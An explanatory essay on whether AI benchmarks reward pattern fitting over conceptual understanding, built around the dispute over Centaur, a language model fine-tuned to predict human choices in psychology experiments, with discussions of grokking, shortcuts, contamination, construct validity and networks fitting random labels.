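# Do AI benchmarks reward pattern fitting over conceptual understanding?

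## The claim, its three parts and the terms it uses

In May 2026 Chris Burr, a senior researcher at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) are "flexible enough to fit almost any pattern". He said the headline scores people use to judge them "reward fit and benchmark advances rather than deeper understanding and conceptual nuance". He was commenting on a dispute over Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Its makers presented it as a step towards a single model of human cognition. Liu and Ding (2026) replied in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that it relies on superficial statistical cues in the data.

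Burr noted that Liu and Ding had tested Centaur on only four tasks, and that it still did best with its context intact. He therefore considered the wider programme "not refuted", though he thought Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". His remark about frontier models in general goes much further than his criticism of Centaur, and it combines three claims.

The capacity claim is that models have so many adjustable parts that they can match almost any regularity in their data, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The incentive claim is that if developers keep whatever raises the score, they may end up selecting for fit to the benchmark. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, connects this worry with Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistical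 measure becomes unreliable once people compete on it. The evidence claim is about what we can conclude from a model's behaviour. Burr held that a model must do more than predict what people do to capture something about cognition, and that Centaur offers "behaviourist-style evidence" at best.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. If models can fit anything but the tests are so good that only real ability scores well, then selection by score favours ability and the flexibility does no harm. There is some support for this possibility. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors submit models repeatedly against the same hidden test data, and found little sign that the repetition had produced models tuned to the peculiarities of the test. (The contests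 predate today's models, and the method would not catch a misleading cue that runs through training and test data alike.)

The incentive claim doesn't require a flexible model. A program that always picks the longest option in a multiple-choice test can fit only one pattern, but a developer who looks only at the score will keep it for as long as the longest option is usually right. The evidence claim is about inferring inner process from outward behaviour, so it could be true even if models were rigid and tests didn't reward pattern fitting over understanding. It could also be false in the real world, if well-designed behavioural experiments can distinguish understanding from imitation where headline scores cannot.

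### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The best pet is a", it might give "dog" a slightly higher probability than "cat". An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the objective of predicting the next token does not specify how a model should do it. Both counts of word sequences and some knowledge of pets would help a model complete the sentence about pets.

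Developers then train the model further on narrower data, which is called fine-tuning. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name, they increasingly try to make models more capable by refining them after the initial training.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for that phenomenon, and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The headline score is the average over all the questions.

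The remaining terms are easier to explain using a network much smaller than a chatbot. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. The network was trained on 30% of them, with the answers but no statement of the rule. The other 70% were held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training and used for testing.

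Accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. This is overfitting, in which a system learns features specific to its training data and does badly on new data. The experimenters kept training, and after around 10,000 passes through the data, held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

If the held-out sums had slipped into the training set, the early network would also have scored 100% on the test, and nobody could have distinguished it from the later one by score. This presence of test material in the training data is called contamination. It is a current problem for language models because developers collect training text from the web, where benchmarks are also available. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya reported in 2024 that OpenAI had acknowledged that portions of two well-known benchmarks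 were in GPT-4's training data.

A shortcut is a different fault. If someone turns the clock sums into a multiple-choice test and always puts the correct answer second, a network that picks the second option will get every question right, including held-out ones, without doing any addition. Real datasets contain subtler shortcuts. In one test of common sense described by Ananya, a storm brings a tree down through a roof, and the model must decide whether "it" in the next sentence means the tree or the roof. If the sentence is about getting "it" repaired, a model can choose the roof just because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered such sentences until they made no sense, the language model RoBERTa still chose correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

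Ding told Live Science that if training and test samples share the same shortcuts, a model that relies on them will still score well on held-out data. He calls this overfitting too. Held-out data expose a network that has memorised its training sums, but exposing the second-option trick requires shuffling the options. That makes it an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its examples differ in kind from the training data.

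Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. The late clock network's score is genuine, but it doesn't justify crediting the network with "mathematical reasoning". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a standard check: scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should diverge from scores on tests of other abilities. The clock network would fail this check because it can't solve word problems, which also test mathematical reasoning. For language models, a mismatch between what a test measures and what it is said to measure is harder to spot, and benchmark designers often don't check for it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity.

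### Three things that go by the name of pattern fitting

The networks in the clock example produce right answers in three different ways. The early network recalled stored answers, and the imagined multiple-choice network used a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues examined the late network's internal workings to find out what it was doing.

They found that it turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on a circle. For a number *a* it computes the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the angle winds round. It then combines two numbers with a school identity:

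cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A matching identity gives the sine. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct hour. The scores wrap around automatically because sines and cosines repeat. At any one winding speed, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five speeds, or frequencies. Only the right answer scores high at all five. Performance fell to chance when the experimenters deleted those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since explained how training takes a simpler two-layer network from memorised answers to the circular method.

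So the pattern the late network fits is addition. Its data and training objective were the same throughout, which makes it hard to treat fitting and understanding as simple opposites. "It only fits patterns" is a serious complaint about a system that relies on recall or shortcuts, but hardly one about a system that has learned the general rule, unless understanding requires more than having the rule.

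Larger models do not fit neatly under these headings. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama3-8B, a fairly small language model of that year, completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found individual units that respond to rough numerical features of the problem, but no single procedure for subtraction and no table of stored answers. One unit, for example, fires when the result lies between 150 and 180. Each unit slightly favours the answers that fit its pattern, and their combined effect produces 158. About 200 such units per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It falls somewhere between shortcuts and the general rule, since the size of a result is relevant to subtraction but does not determine the exact answer. Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures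 are typical, with recall, shortcuts and general rules operating in the same model and sometimes overriding each other. If they are right, whether a model fits patterns or understands has to be judged separately for each task.

### What would count as conceptual understanding

On the most modest reading, a system understands a concept if it can use it reliably in tasks it has not met before. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a similar definition from Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success is not a coincidence. Evidence of such understanding would be success on out-of-distribution tests, with controls that rule out recall and shortcuts. The late clock network meets this standard only for sums on a 113-hour clock, so a claim of understanding in this sense always needs to state the range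 of tasks it covers.

A stricter reading of understanding requires a model to use a concept consistently. Anyone who grasps that beads of perspiration on a man's brow imply sweat on his face should give the same verdict when the second sentence is slightly reworded. Ananya describes a test of this by Erik Arakelyan and colleagues. They took sentence pairs that six language models had judged correctly, paraphrased one sentence in each pair without changing its meaning, and asked again. The models reversed up to 58% of their decisions on sentences from outside the training data. An accuracy score on the original pairs would not show this, because the models had judged them all correctly. Under this reading, consistency across paraphrases, and between a definition and its applications, would count as evidence of understanding.

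Others look for conceptual understanding inside the model. Beckmann and Queloz define it as having one internal feature that connects the different ways a thing can appear. Their main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers found a feature in it that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and that reaches full strength only for that bridge. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. Such findings are mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about the internal states and computations behind an output. The intervention matters most because a feature could respond to the bridge without affecting what the model writes.

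Some people require more than reliable use, coherence and the right internals before they count a model as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz do not find in language models the human habit of overriding one's own rules of thumb in search of a few principles that cover many cases. Researchers could test for this habit by checking whether a model drops its shortcuts once it has the rule. The clock network dropped its memorised answers, but only when training penalised large weights. Some philosophers require conscious experience, in which case it is unclear whether any observation would count as evidence of understanding.

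Burr did not say which of these he meant. A better benchmark could reward understanding if it means reliable use, but no benchmark score alone could establish it if it depends on internal structure or experience.

### Behavioural evidence without behaviourism

Behavioural evidence comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, and it can make the system look more or less capable than it is. Cognitive scientists separate competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular test. Shortcuts can produce good performance without competence. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), warn against the opposite mistake of reading every failure as a missing ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that make mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". The word may reach the model as the three tokens "str",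 "aw" and "berry", so the problem is more like one of perception than of reasoning. Similarly, the clock network's held-out score stayed low for a time after it had formed its general method, because memorised answers were still interfering.

Behaviour can still be useful evidence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, retells the case of Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans, a German horse, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 an official inquiry judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. By 1907 Pfungst had concluded that the horse was using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Behavioural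 evidence alone was enough to overturn the claim about arithmetic and replace it with a better one.

Behaviourism is a much stronger thesis. It holds that having a mental capacity is simply behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, so there is no further fact for the behaviour to be evidence of. Pfungst did not need this thesis, because he treated the taps as evidence of a hidden process. Burr's phrase "behaviourist-style evidence" blurs the distinction a little. He may mean that predicting people's choices in familiar kinds of experiment reveals little about how they make them. In that case, the remedy is a more searching experiment, of the kind Liu and Ding attempted. If he means that no record of behaviour could ever be enough, he needs a philosophical argument, such as Ned Block's about a machine that answers everything from a stored table.

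## Centaur: a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments

Most models in psychology cover one kind of behaviour. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn or plan. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict what people do in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

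### How Binz and colleagues built it

The data came from 160 existing experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues transcribed the experiments into English, with one document for each participant's whole session, and named the collection Psych-101. In a typical session, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines labelled B and C. The document starts with the instructions, then records each choice and its result, such as pressing C and losing 8 points or pressing B and getting nothing. Double angle brackets surround each key press. Other sessions involve choosing between gambles, remembering letters, forecasting the weather from cards or picking the odd one out of three objects.

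Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They left those weights alone and added small trainable parts, called low-rank adapters, to the model's layers. If a layer multiplies its input *X* by a matrix of weights *W*, the adapted layer computes

*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

Here *L*₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, *L*₂ expands them to the layer's full width, and *α* scales the correction. Fine-tuning changes only *L*₁ and *L*₂. The adapters total 0.15% of Llama's size, and one pass through Psych-101 took about five days on a single graphics processor.

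Training counted errors only at the tokens that record a human choice. Centaur therefore did not have to learn to write the instructions or slot-machine results, only to use them where they helped predict the next choice. Most of the later dispute is about how much they helped.

### The score, and a rule that does well on it

Before each human choice, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. The penalty for that choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual response. The penalty is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. Guessing evenly among *k* options always gives a penalty of ln *k*. The average penalty over all choices is the mean negative log-likelihood, and lower is better.

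Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for a collection of models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Since e to the power −0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

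To see what such a score can hide, suppose that someone playing the slot machines presses the same key as last time on 95% of trials. Take a rule that always gives the previous key a 90% chance. In twenty trials it pays a penalty of 0.105 nineteen times and a penalty of 2.303 once, so its average is

(19 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 20 ≈ 0.22

Guessing would score 0.69. The rule closes most of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction, even though it ignores the points. If the machines swapped payouts, its predictions would stay the same until the player changed keys.

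A typical model from psychology works quite differently. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, one of the standard accounts of learning from reward, keeps a value *V* for each machine and updates it after every result *r*:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

(This *α* is a learning rate and is unrelated to the adapters.) If *α* is 0.5 and a machine valued at 0.5 pays out 1, its value rises to 0.75. The model then gives the more valuable machine a higher chance of being the next choice. This is a hypothesis about why people stay with a machine. They may stay because they have learned that it pays. The repetition rule uses only the fact that they stay, yet it can easily score better than the learning model.

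### What Centaur predicted

Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, the model it was fine-tuned from, in every experiment that Binz and colleagues compared. It also beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they had one to compare. Predicting a new participant's choices in a familiar experiment is an easy case, though, so the researchers also altered the experiments.

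The first alteration changed only the story. In the "two-step task", a player picks a spaceship, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien there for treasure. Psych-101 contains that version, but not one with magic carpets in place of spaceships. On the carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and the specialised model 0.61. The second alteration changed the structure by adding a third option to a two-option task. Centaur scored 0.42 and Llama 0.62. The specialised model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options, but its settings came from the two-option version. Finally, Binz and colleagues tried questions modelled on the logic section of a law school admission test. They had kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Centaur also did better than Llama on six further kinds of experiment, although the difference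 in one of them could have been due to chance.

These out-of-distribution tests rule out the idea that Centaur merely memorised its training sessions. They are weaker evidence against something like the repetition rule. People playing for treasure probably repeat their choices about as often in the carpet version as in the spaceship version, so a rule Centaur learned from one version would also work on the other. Centaur's results on the logic questions are harder to explain this way.

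Binz and colleagues concluded, fairly cautiously, that "data-driven discovery of domain-general models of cognition is a promising research direction" and that the next step was to turn the model into a theory. Calling Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" suggests a stronger claim, and most critics responded to that claim.

One check in the paper already pointed to the importance of earlier choices. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how inconsistent people are. Centaur beat the estimate. This was possible because the standard estimate treats each choice separately, whereas Centaur's input included the participant's earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response independently, it did about as well as the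 specialised models. In those two experiments, at least, its lead over them depended on the context.

### Prediction and free-running behaviour

In all these tests, Centaur received the participant's real history before each prediction, so its wrong predictions were not carried into the next trial. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argued that a model of human behaviour should also be able to produce that behaviour by itself, with its own choices added to the text instead of a person's. They call this generative performance, as opposed to predictive performance.

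The repetition rule shows how a rule can predict a person's choices without behaving like that person. It predicted the choices of someone trying to win rather well, but when it generates its own choices, it changes keys about once in ten trials, regardless of the payouts.

Namazova and colleagues first used a task in which one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after fifty trials. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but the choices came from a simulated player following the Rescorla–Wagner rule rather than from people, which weakens the comparison. When Centaur played by itself, it shifted only weakly towards the machine that had become the better one, and in some runs it pressed the same key to the end. Llama switched more convincingly. People and animals typically notice the swap and switch within several trials, so the runs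 in which Centaur never switched are unlike human behaviour.

They also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and have to find the new rule when the old one changes without warning. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it kept using old rules and stopped using correct ones much more often than people do.

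The third task is harder to interpret because Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play it on its own, and had reported success. In the "horizon task", a player makes four instructed choices between two machines, then either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and sought out the less familiar machine to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues plotted how often the better machine was chosen as the free choices ran out. In Centaur's choices they found neither the difference between short and long games nor the gradual improvement that people show. A player can earn a normal total while exploring at the wrong times, so the similar scores don't show that Centaur explores as people do. The two findings on exploration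 are harder to reconcile, since they rest on different statistics and someone would have to compute both on the same runs.

Binz and colleagues reported other free-running results that favour Centaur. In the two-step task, its runs varied as people do, with some relying on a plan, some on simple reward and some on a mixture. The evidence therefore shows that the prediction score is a poor guide to whether Centaur will fail in free-running tests, not that it always fails them. The better test here is still behavioural, which counts against the broadest version of Burr's claim about evidence.

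### Taking away what the task needs

A second way to find out how a system achieves its score is to remove information that the task requires and see whether the score falls. The method comes from tests of sentence inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018 two groups, one led by Suchin Gururangan and the other by Adam Poliak, trained systems that received only the second sentence. The task requires both sentences, so these systems should have done no better than guessing, but on several datasets they did much better. The people paid to write the sentences had tended to use words such as "nobody" when asked for a contradiction, for instance, so a system could predict the answer from those words without comparing the sentences.

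Xie and Zhu applied the idea to Centaur in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). They found that it beat specialised models even when the text no longer contained a psychological task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reconstructs what Xie and Zhu removed. In one experiment, participants judge a quantity from several cues and answer on a nine-point scale. Xie and Zhu deleted the cues, leaving little except the list of allowed answers and the sequence of answers given. In other experiments, they kept the task but deleted the participant's earlier choices, and Centaur did worse than the specialised models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from the way each human choice depends on the ones before.

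Liu and Ding, whose paper prompted Burr's remarks, removed more. They used the four experiments in which Centaur had done best: the judgement from cues, a slot-machine task in which neighbouring options give similar rewards, a gardening task, and a task about learning rewards under several goals. In the gardening task, participants learn from experience which trees will grow in a northern garden and which in a southern one, given how leafy and branchy each tree is.

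In the first condition, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions and kept the record of the trials. Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four experiments, and it beat Llama in two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful reader could work out the gardening task from the record of its trials. The record describes each tree, the key the participant pressed, the points gained and the points the other key would have brought.

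Liu and Ding anticipated this, and in another condition they replaced the instructions with a misleading one, "You must always output the character J". They specified that it applied wherever the double angle bracket appeared, regardless of meaning or grammar, and overrode every other rule. A model that followed the instruction would always choose J and so predict people's choices badly. Centaur still predicted them well, again beating the specialised models in all four experiments and Llama in two.

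Liu and Ding took this to mean that Centaur does not understand instructions. But the text below the misleading instruction was still the record of a real participant, who had clearly not been pressing J every time. In the judgement task the answers are numbers, so the record would contain no J at all. Someone who understood the instruction and had to predict the participant's next response would have good reason to discount it. The condition shows that Centaur does not obey instructions that conflict with the record. Because Centaur was trained to predict people, this does not show whether it understood the instruction.

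The most drastic condition left only the choices, such as a series of I and J. Neither objection applies here, because there are no trees, points or instructions left to infer anything from. With only the choice history, Centaur still predicted choices significantly better than the specialised models in two of the four experiments, even though those models include a full account of the task.

In every experiment, though, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions, so it was using something besides the bare sequence. Liu and Ding suggest that the original text may have helped because it resembles the text used in fine-tuning. That is possible, but their design cannot distinguish it from the possibility that Centaur used the content.

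### Which information matters

Oh and Gobet tried to separate the two. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. They divided the text into four kinds of information: the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw), the outcomes, and the history of choices. Then they removed these in steps. In the second step, the important one, they kept the layout of every trial but replaced the content with placeholders, so that "you get 85 points" would become "you get some points". A model should still predict well after this change if it depends on the familiar look of the text, but not if it depends on the trees and the points.

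To compare experiments with different numbers of options, they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

*R* = (ln *k* − score after removal) / (ln *k* − score with full text)

A value of 1 means that the model lost nothing and 0 means that it is back to guessing. Averaged over eight of their models and 27 experiments, *R* was 0.84 without instructions and −0.12 once they had also masked the stimuli and outcomes. It fell to −0.26 when only the choice history remained. The masking step accounts for 75.7% of the total loss, and the instructions for 12.5%. (The paper's abstract words this as 75.7% of the learned information, but the figure is a share of the fall from beginning to end.)

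Those averages are for Oh and Gobet's own models. They also ran the original Centaur through the same steps. Its results on Liu and Ding's four experiments follow, given as mean negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Guessing | Specialised model | Centaur, full text | Instructions removed | Stimuli and outcomes masked | Choice history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
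| Judgement from cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Neighbouring slot machines | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Rewards under several goals | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

(The specialised models' scores are those that Binz and colleagues published. Oh and Gobet's rerun of Centaur mostly agrees with the published scores too, although for gardening it gave 0.49 where the original paper had 0.38.)

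In the gardening task, the specialised model's predictions were worse than guessing. Centaur, given only the choice history, did exactly as well as guessing, so it still beat the specialised model by a wide margin. Beating a specialised model without seeing the task therefore proves little unless that model predicts well. Guessing is a safer baseline. Measured against it, Centaur with only the choice history keeps none of its advantage in the gardening task, about a quarter in the judgement task and about half in the other two. Past choices do help predict the next one in three of these four experiments, but not enough to explain Centaur's scores in any of them.

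Across the 32 experiments that Oh and Gobet could treat this way, the original Centaur averaged 0.67 with the full text, 0.73 without instructions, 1.00 with the content masked and 1.04 with only the history. Liu and Ding were therefore right that the instructions contribute little, as Oh and Gobet acknowledge. But results from this wider range of experiments don't support Liu and Ding's larger conclusion that Centaur relies on superficial cues in the choices.

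Part of the 75.7% may come from the strangeness of the masked text rather than the loss of information the models had been using. A model that knows nothing can match guessing by giving every option the same chance, so an *R* below zero means that the altered text misled it. In one version of the two-step task, the original Centaur's error rose from 0.48 with the full text to 1.18 with the content masked, compared with 0.69 for guessing, because it was confident in wrong predictions. Oh and Gobet saw a similar effect in four experiments, where their models did better after losing more of the text. They suspect that the models treated a phrase like "some points" as a real result.

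This makes removal tests easier to interpret when a model does well than when it does badly. A model that does well without some piece of information did not need it, but if a model does badly, it may have needed the information, or the odd text may have made its predictions worse.

Oh and Gobet's other test avoids the problem because it only changes the order of real trials. They shuffled each participant's earlier trials fifty times and checked whether the prediction for the next one changed. In the odd-one-out experiment, every trial is independent, so the order should not matter, and the fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed. The predictions did change in an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, where each offer depends on the participant's previous answer. A model that applied a sequential habit everywhere would have been sensitive to order in both experiments.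 With only two experiments, this is suggestive at most, but it fits Oh and Gobet's view that the models exploit statistical regularities, many of which are the ones the tasks are about. The clock network's addition was also a regularity that its task was about.

### Familiar and unfamiliar experiments

The same study's finding about model size bears more directly on headline scores. Size made almost no difference on held-out participants from Psych-101. Oh and Gobet compared eight models from two families, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.537. With larger adapters, even the model with 0.6 billion weights matched the original Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many weights.

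They then tested the eight models on eighteen experiments that had not been used in fine-tuning. These came from Psych-201, a larger collection that Binz and others have since put together. The scores now ran from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread almost nine times as wide, and the larger models were clearly better. On Psych-101, all fourteen fine-tuned models had beaten the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on the new experiments.

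A developer who looked only at the Psych-101 scores would have ranked the models in roughly the right order, but would have had little idea how much better the larger ones were at new experiments. The test was too undemanding to show this gap. This is not contamination or overfitting in the ordinary sense, because the participants in the test were new and the models had not memorised them. The result supports part of Burr's complaint about headline scores, that a good fit to a benchmark can conceal large differences in what models can do elsewhere. It gives less support to the idea that the scores favour the wrong models, since within each family the larger ones did slightly better on Psych-101 too.

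### Other models with similar scores

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested five recent language models on the two-step task. The models had not been fine-tuned on Psych-101, but a retrieval system added relevant documents about how the task works to their input. They came close to Centaur's published fit to human choices, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Centaur's fit may therefore not reflect something it learned about human cognition in particular.

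Binz and colleagues had also reported that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal states better predictors of people's brain activity, measured in a scanner during the two-step task. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without task-specific fine-tuning also closely matched brain data. They argue that it is an "ascription fallacy" to explain Centaur's outputs with the theories that explain human ones, because systems that work in very different ways can produce the same choices.

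The behavioural comparison needs some care because the probabilities behind the models' answers were not consistently available. Da Pelo and colleagues instead had the models predict each of 300 human decisions 150 times and used the share of matching answers as the probability. They set the temperature to zero, at which a model is supposed to give its most likely answer every time, though in practice the answers varied a little. At that setting, a model that assigns one key a 60% probability might well name it in nearly all 150 attempts, so the share is not the same quantity as the probability used in Centaur's score. The result is still a reasonable warning against inferring a mechanism from a good fit, but it is weaker as a precise replication and does not establish how Centaur itself arrives at its predictions.

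### Predicting choices and explaining them

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that psychologists would learn little from Centaur even if further tests showed that it used no shortcuts, because "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". They add that it has not faced severe tests and lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind, so simple manipulations or absurd instructions make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Oh and Gobet defend the models against the charge of pure shortcut learning, but agree that predicting behaviour does not by itself explain it. They write that a model of this type does not specify any mechanism, and they propose using it to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all.

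Binz and colleagues had given an example of such a use. In the experiment they chose, people pick one of two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differ in reliability, rated it positively. From the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the formal model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

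They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formal model did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. So people sometimes followed the more reliable expert even when the ratings were not tied. Binz and colleagues replaced the formal model's switch between the two strategies with a weighted average of them, which takes one extra parameter, and the new model scored 71.7.

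This answers part of the objection. Centaur showed where an explanation of the choices was failing, though it did not explain them itself, and a psychologist can read and test the resulting model without Centaur. But the method depends on what Centaur's good predictions are based on. If they had come from people's habit of repeating a key, the same search would have revealed only a fact about key presses, not how people weigh expert advice.

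## Networks that learn random labels: what flexibility does and does not show

Burr claims that frontier models can fit almost any pattern. Ten years earlier, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this claim on image-recognition networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained the networks on labels that had nothing to do with the pictures.

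### Learning labels that mean nothing

CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 of them and kept 10,000 for testing. In one condition they replaced every training label with a random class, so one ship might be labelled "frog" and the next "horse". A network could get these labels right only by memorising the label for each picture.

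One of the networks, a small version of the Inception design, had about 1.65 million weights. It got 100% of the training labels right whether they were true or random. On the test photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for both, and the random labels slowed training only by a small factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

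When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were randomised, the networks still fitted every label, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A single network could therefore learn real regularities from the correct labels while memorising the random ones.

This undermined the usual explanation of why learning works, which is that a model does about as well on new data as on its training data because it can fit only so many patterns. A straight line cannot pass close to most sets of fifty points, so when one does, the trend is probably real. Statisticians measure this flexibility partly by how well a type of model can fit random labels, and they use the measure to set an upper limit on the gap between training error and error on new data. But a limit that ignores whether the labels are true must also hold for random labels, where the gap was 90 percentage points, so it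 is useless for the true labels, where the gap was only 14.

The other standard explanation for why networks generalise was regularisation, which means techniques that discourage complicated solutions, for example by penalising large weights. When Zhang and colleagues turned these techniques off, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet it fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation helped, but the networks could generalise without it.

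A polynomial shows the problem on a small scale. For any *n* points at different horizontal positions, there is a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 or lower that passes through all of them. Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and add a fourth at *x* = 4 with any height *h*. The curve

*y* = *x* + ((*h* − 4)/6)(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

goes through all four. If *h* is 4, the curve is a straight line and predicts 5 at *x* = 5. If *h* is 10, it predicts 29. The fit is perfect in both cases and would have been perfect for any other *h*, so it is no evidence that the prediction is right. Zhang and colleagues proved something similar for networks. If each of *n* examples consists of *d* numbers, a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can match any set of labels for them.

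### What a good fit is worth

Theories in psychology often have adjustable parameters too, and psychologists often present a close fit to data as support for a theory. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), called this a mistake. They argued that judging a fit requires knowing which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely other results were. Critics replied that some theories, including Kepler's account of the planets, had first won support through good fits. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler pointed out that it was clear what Kepler's theory ruled out, so the observations could easily have contradicted it.

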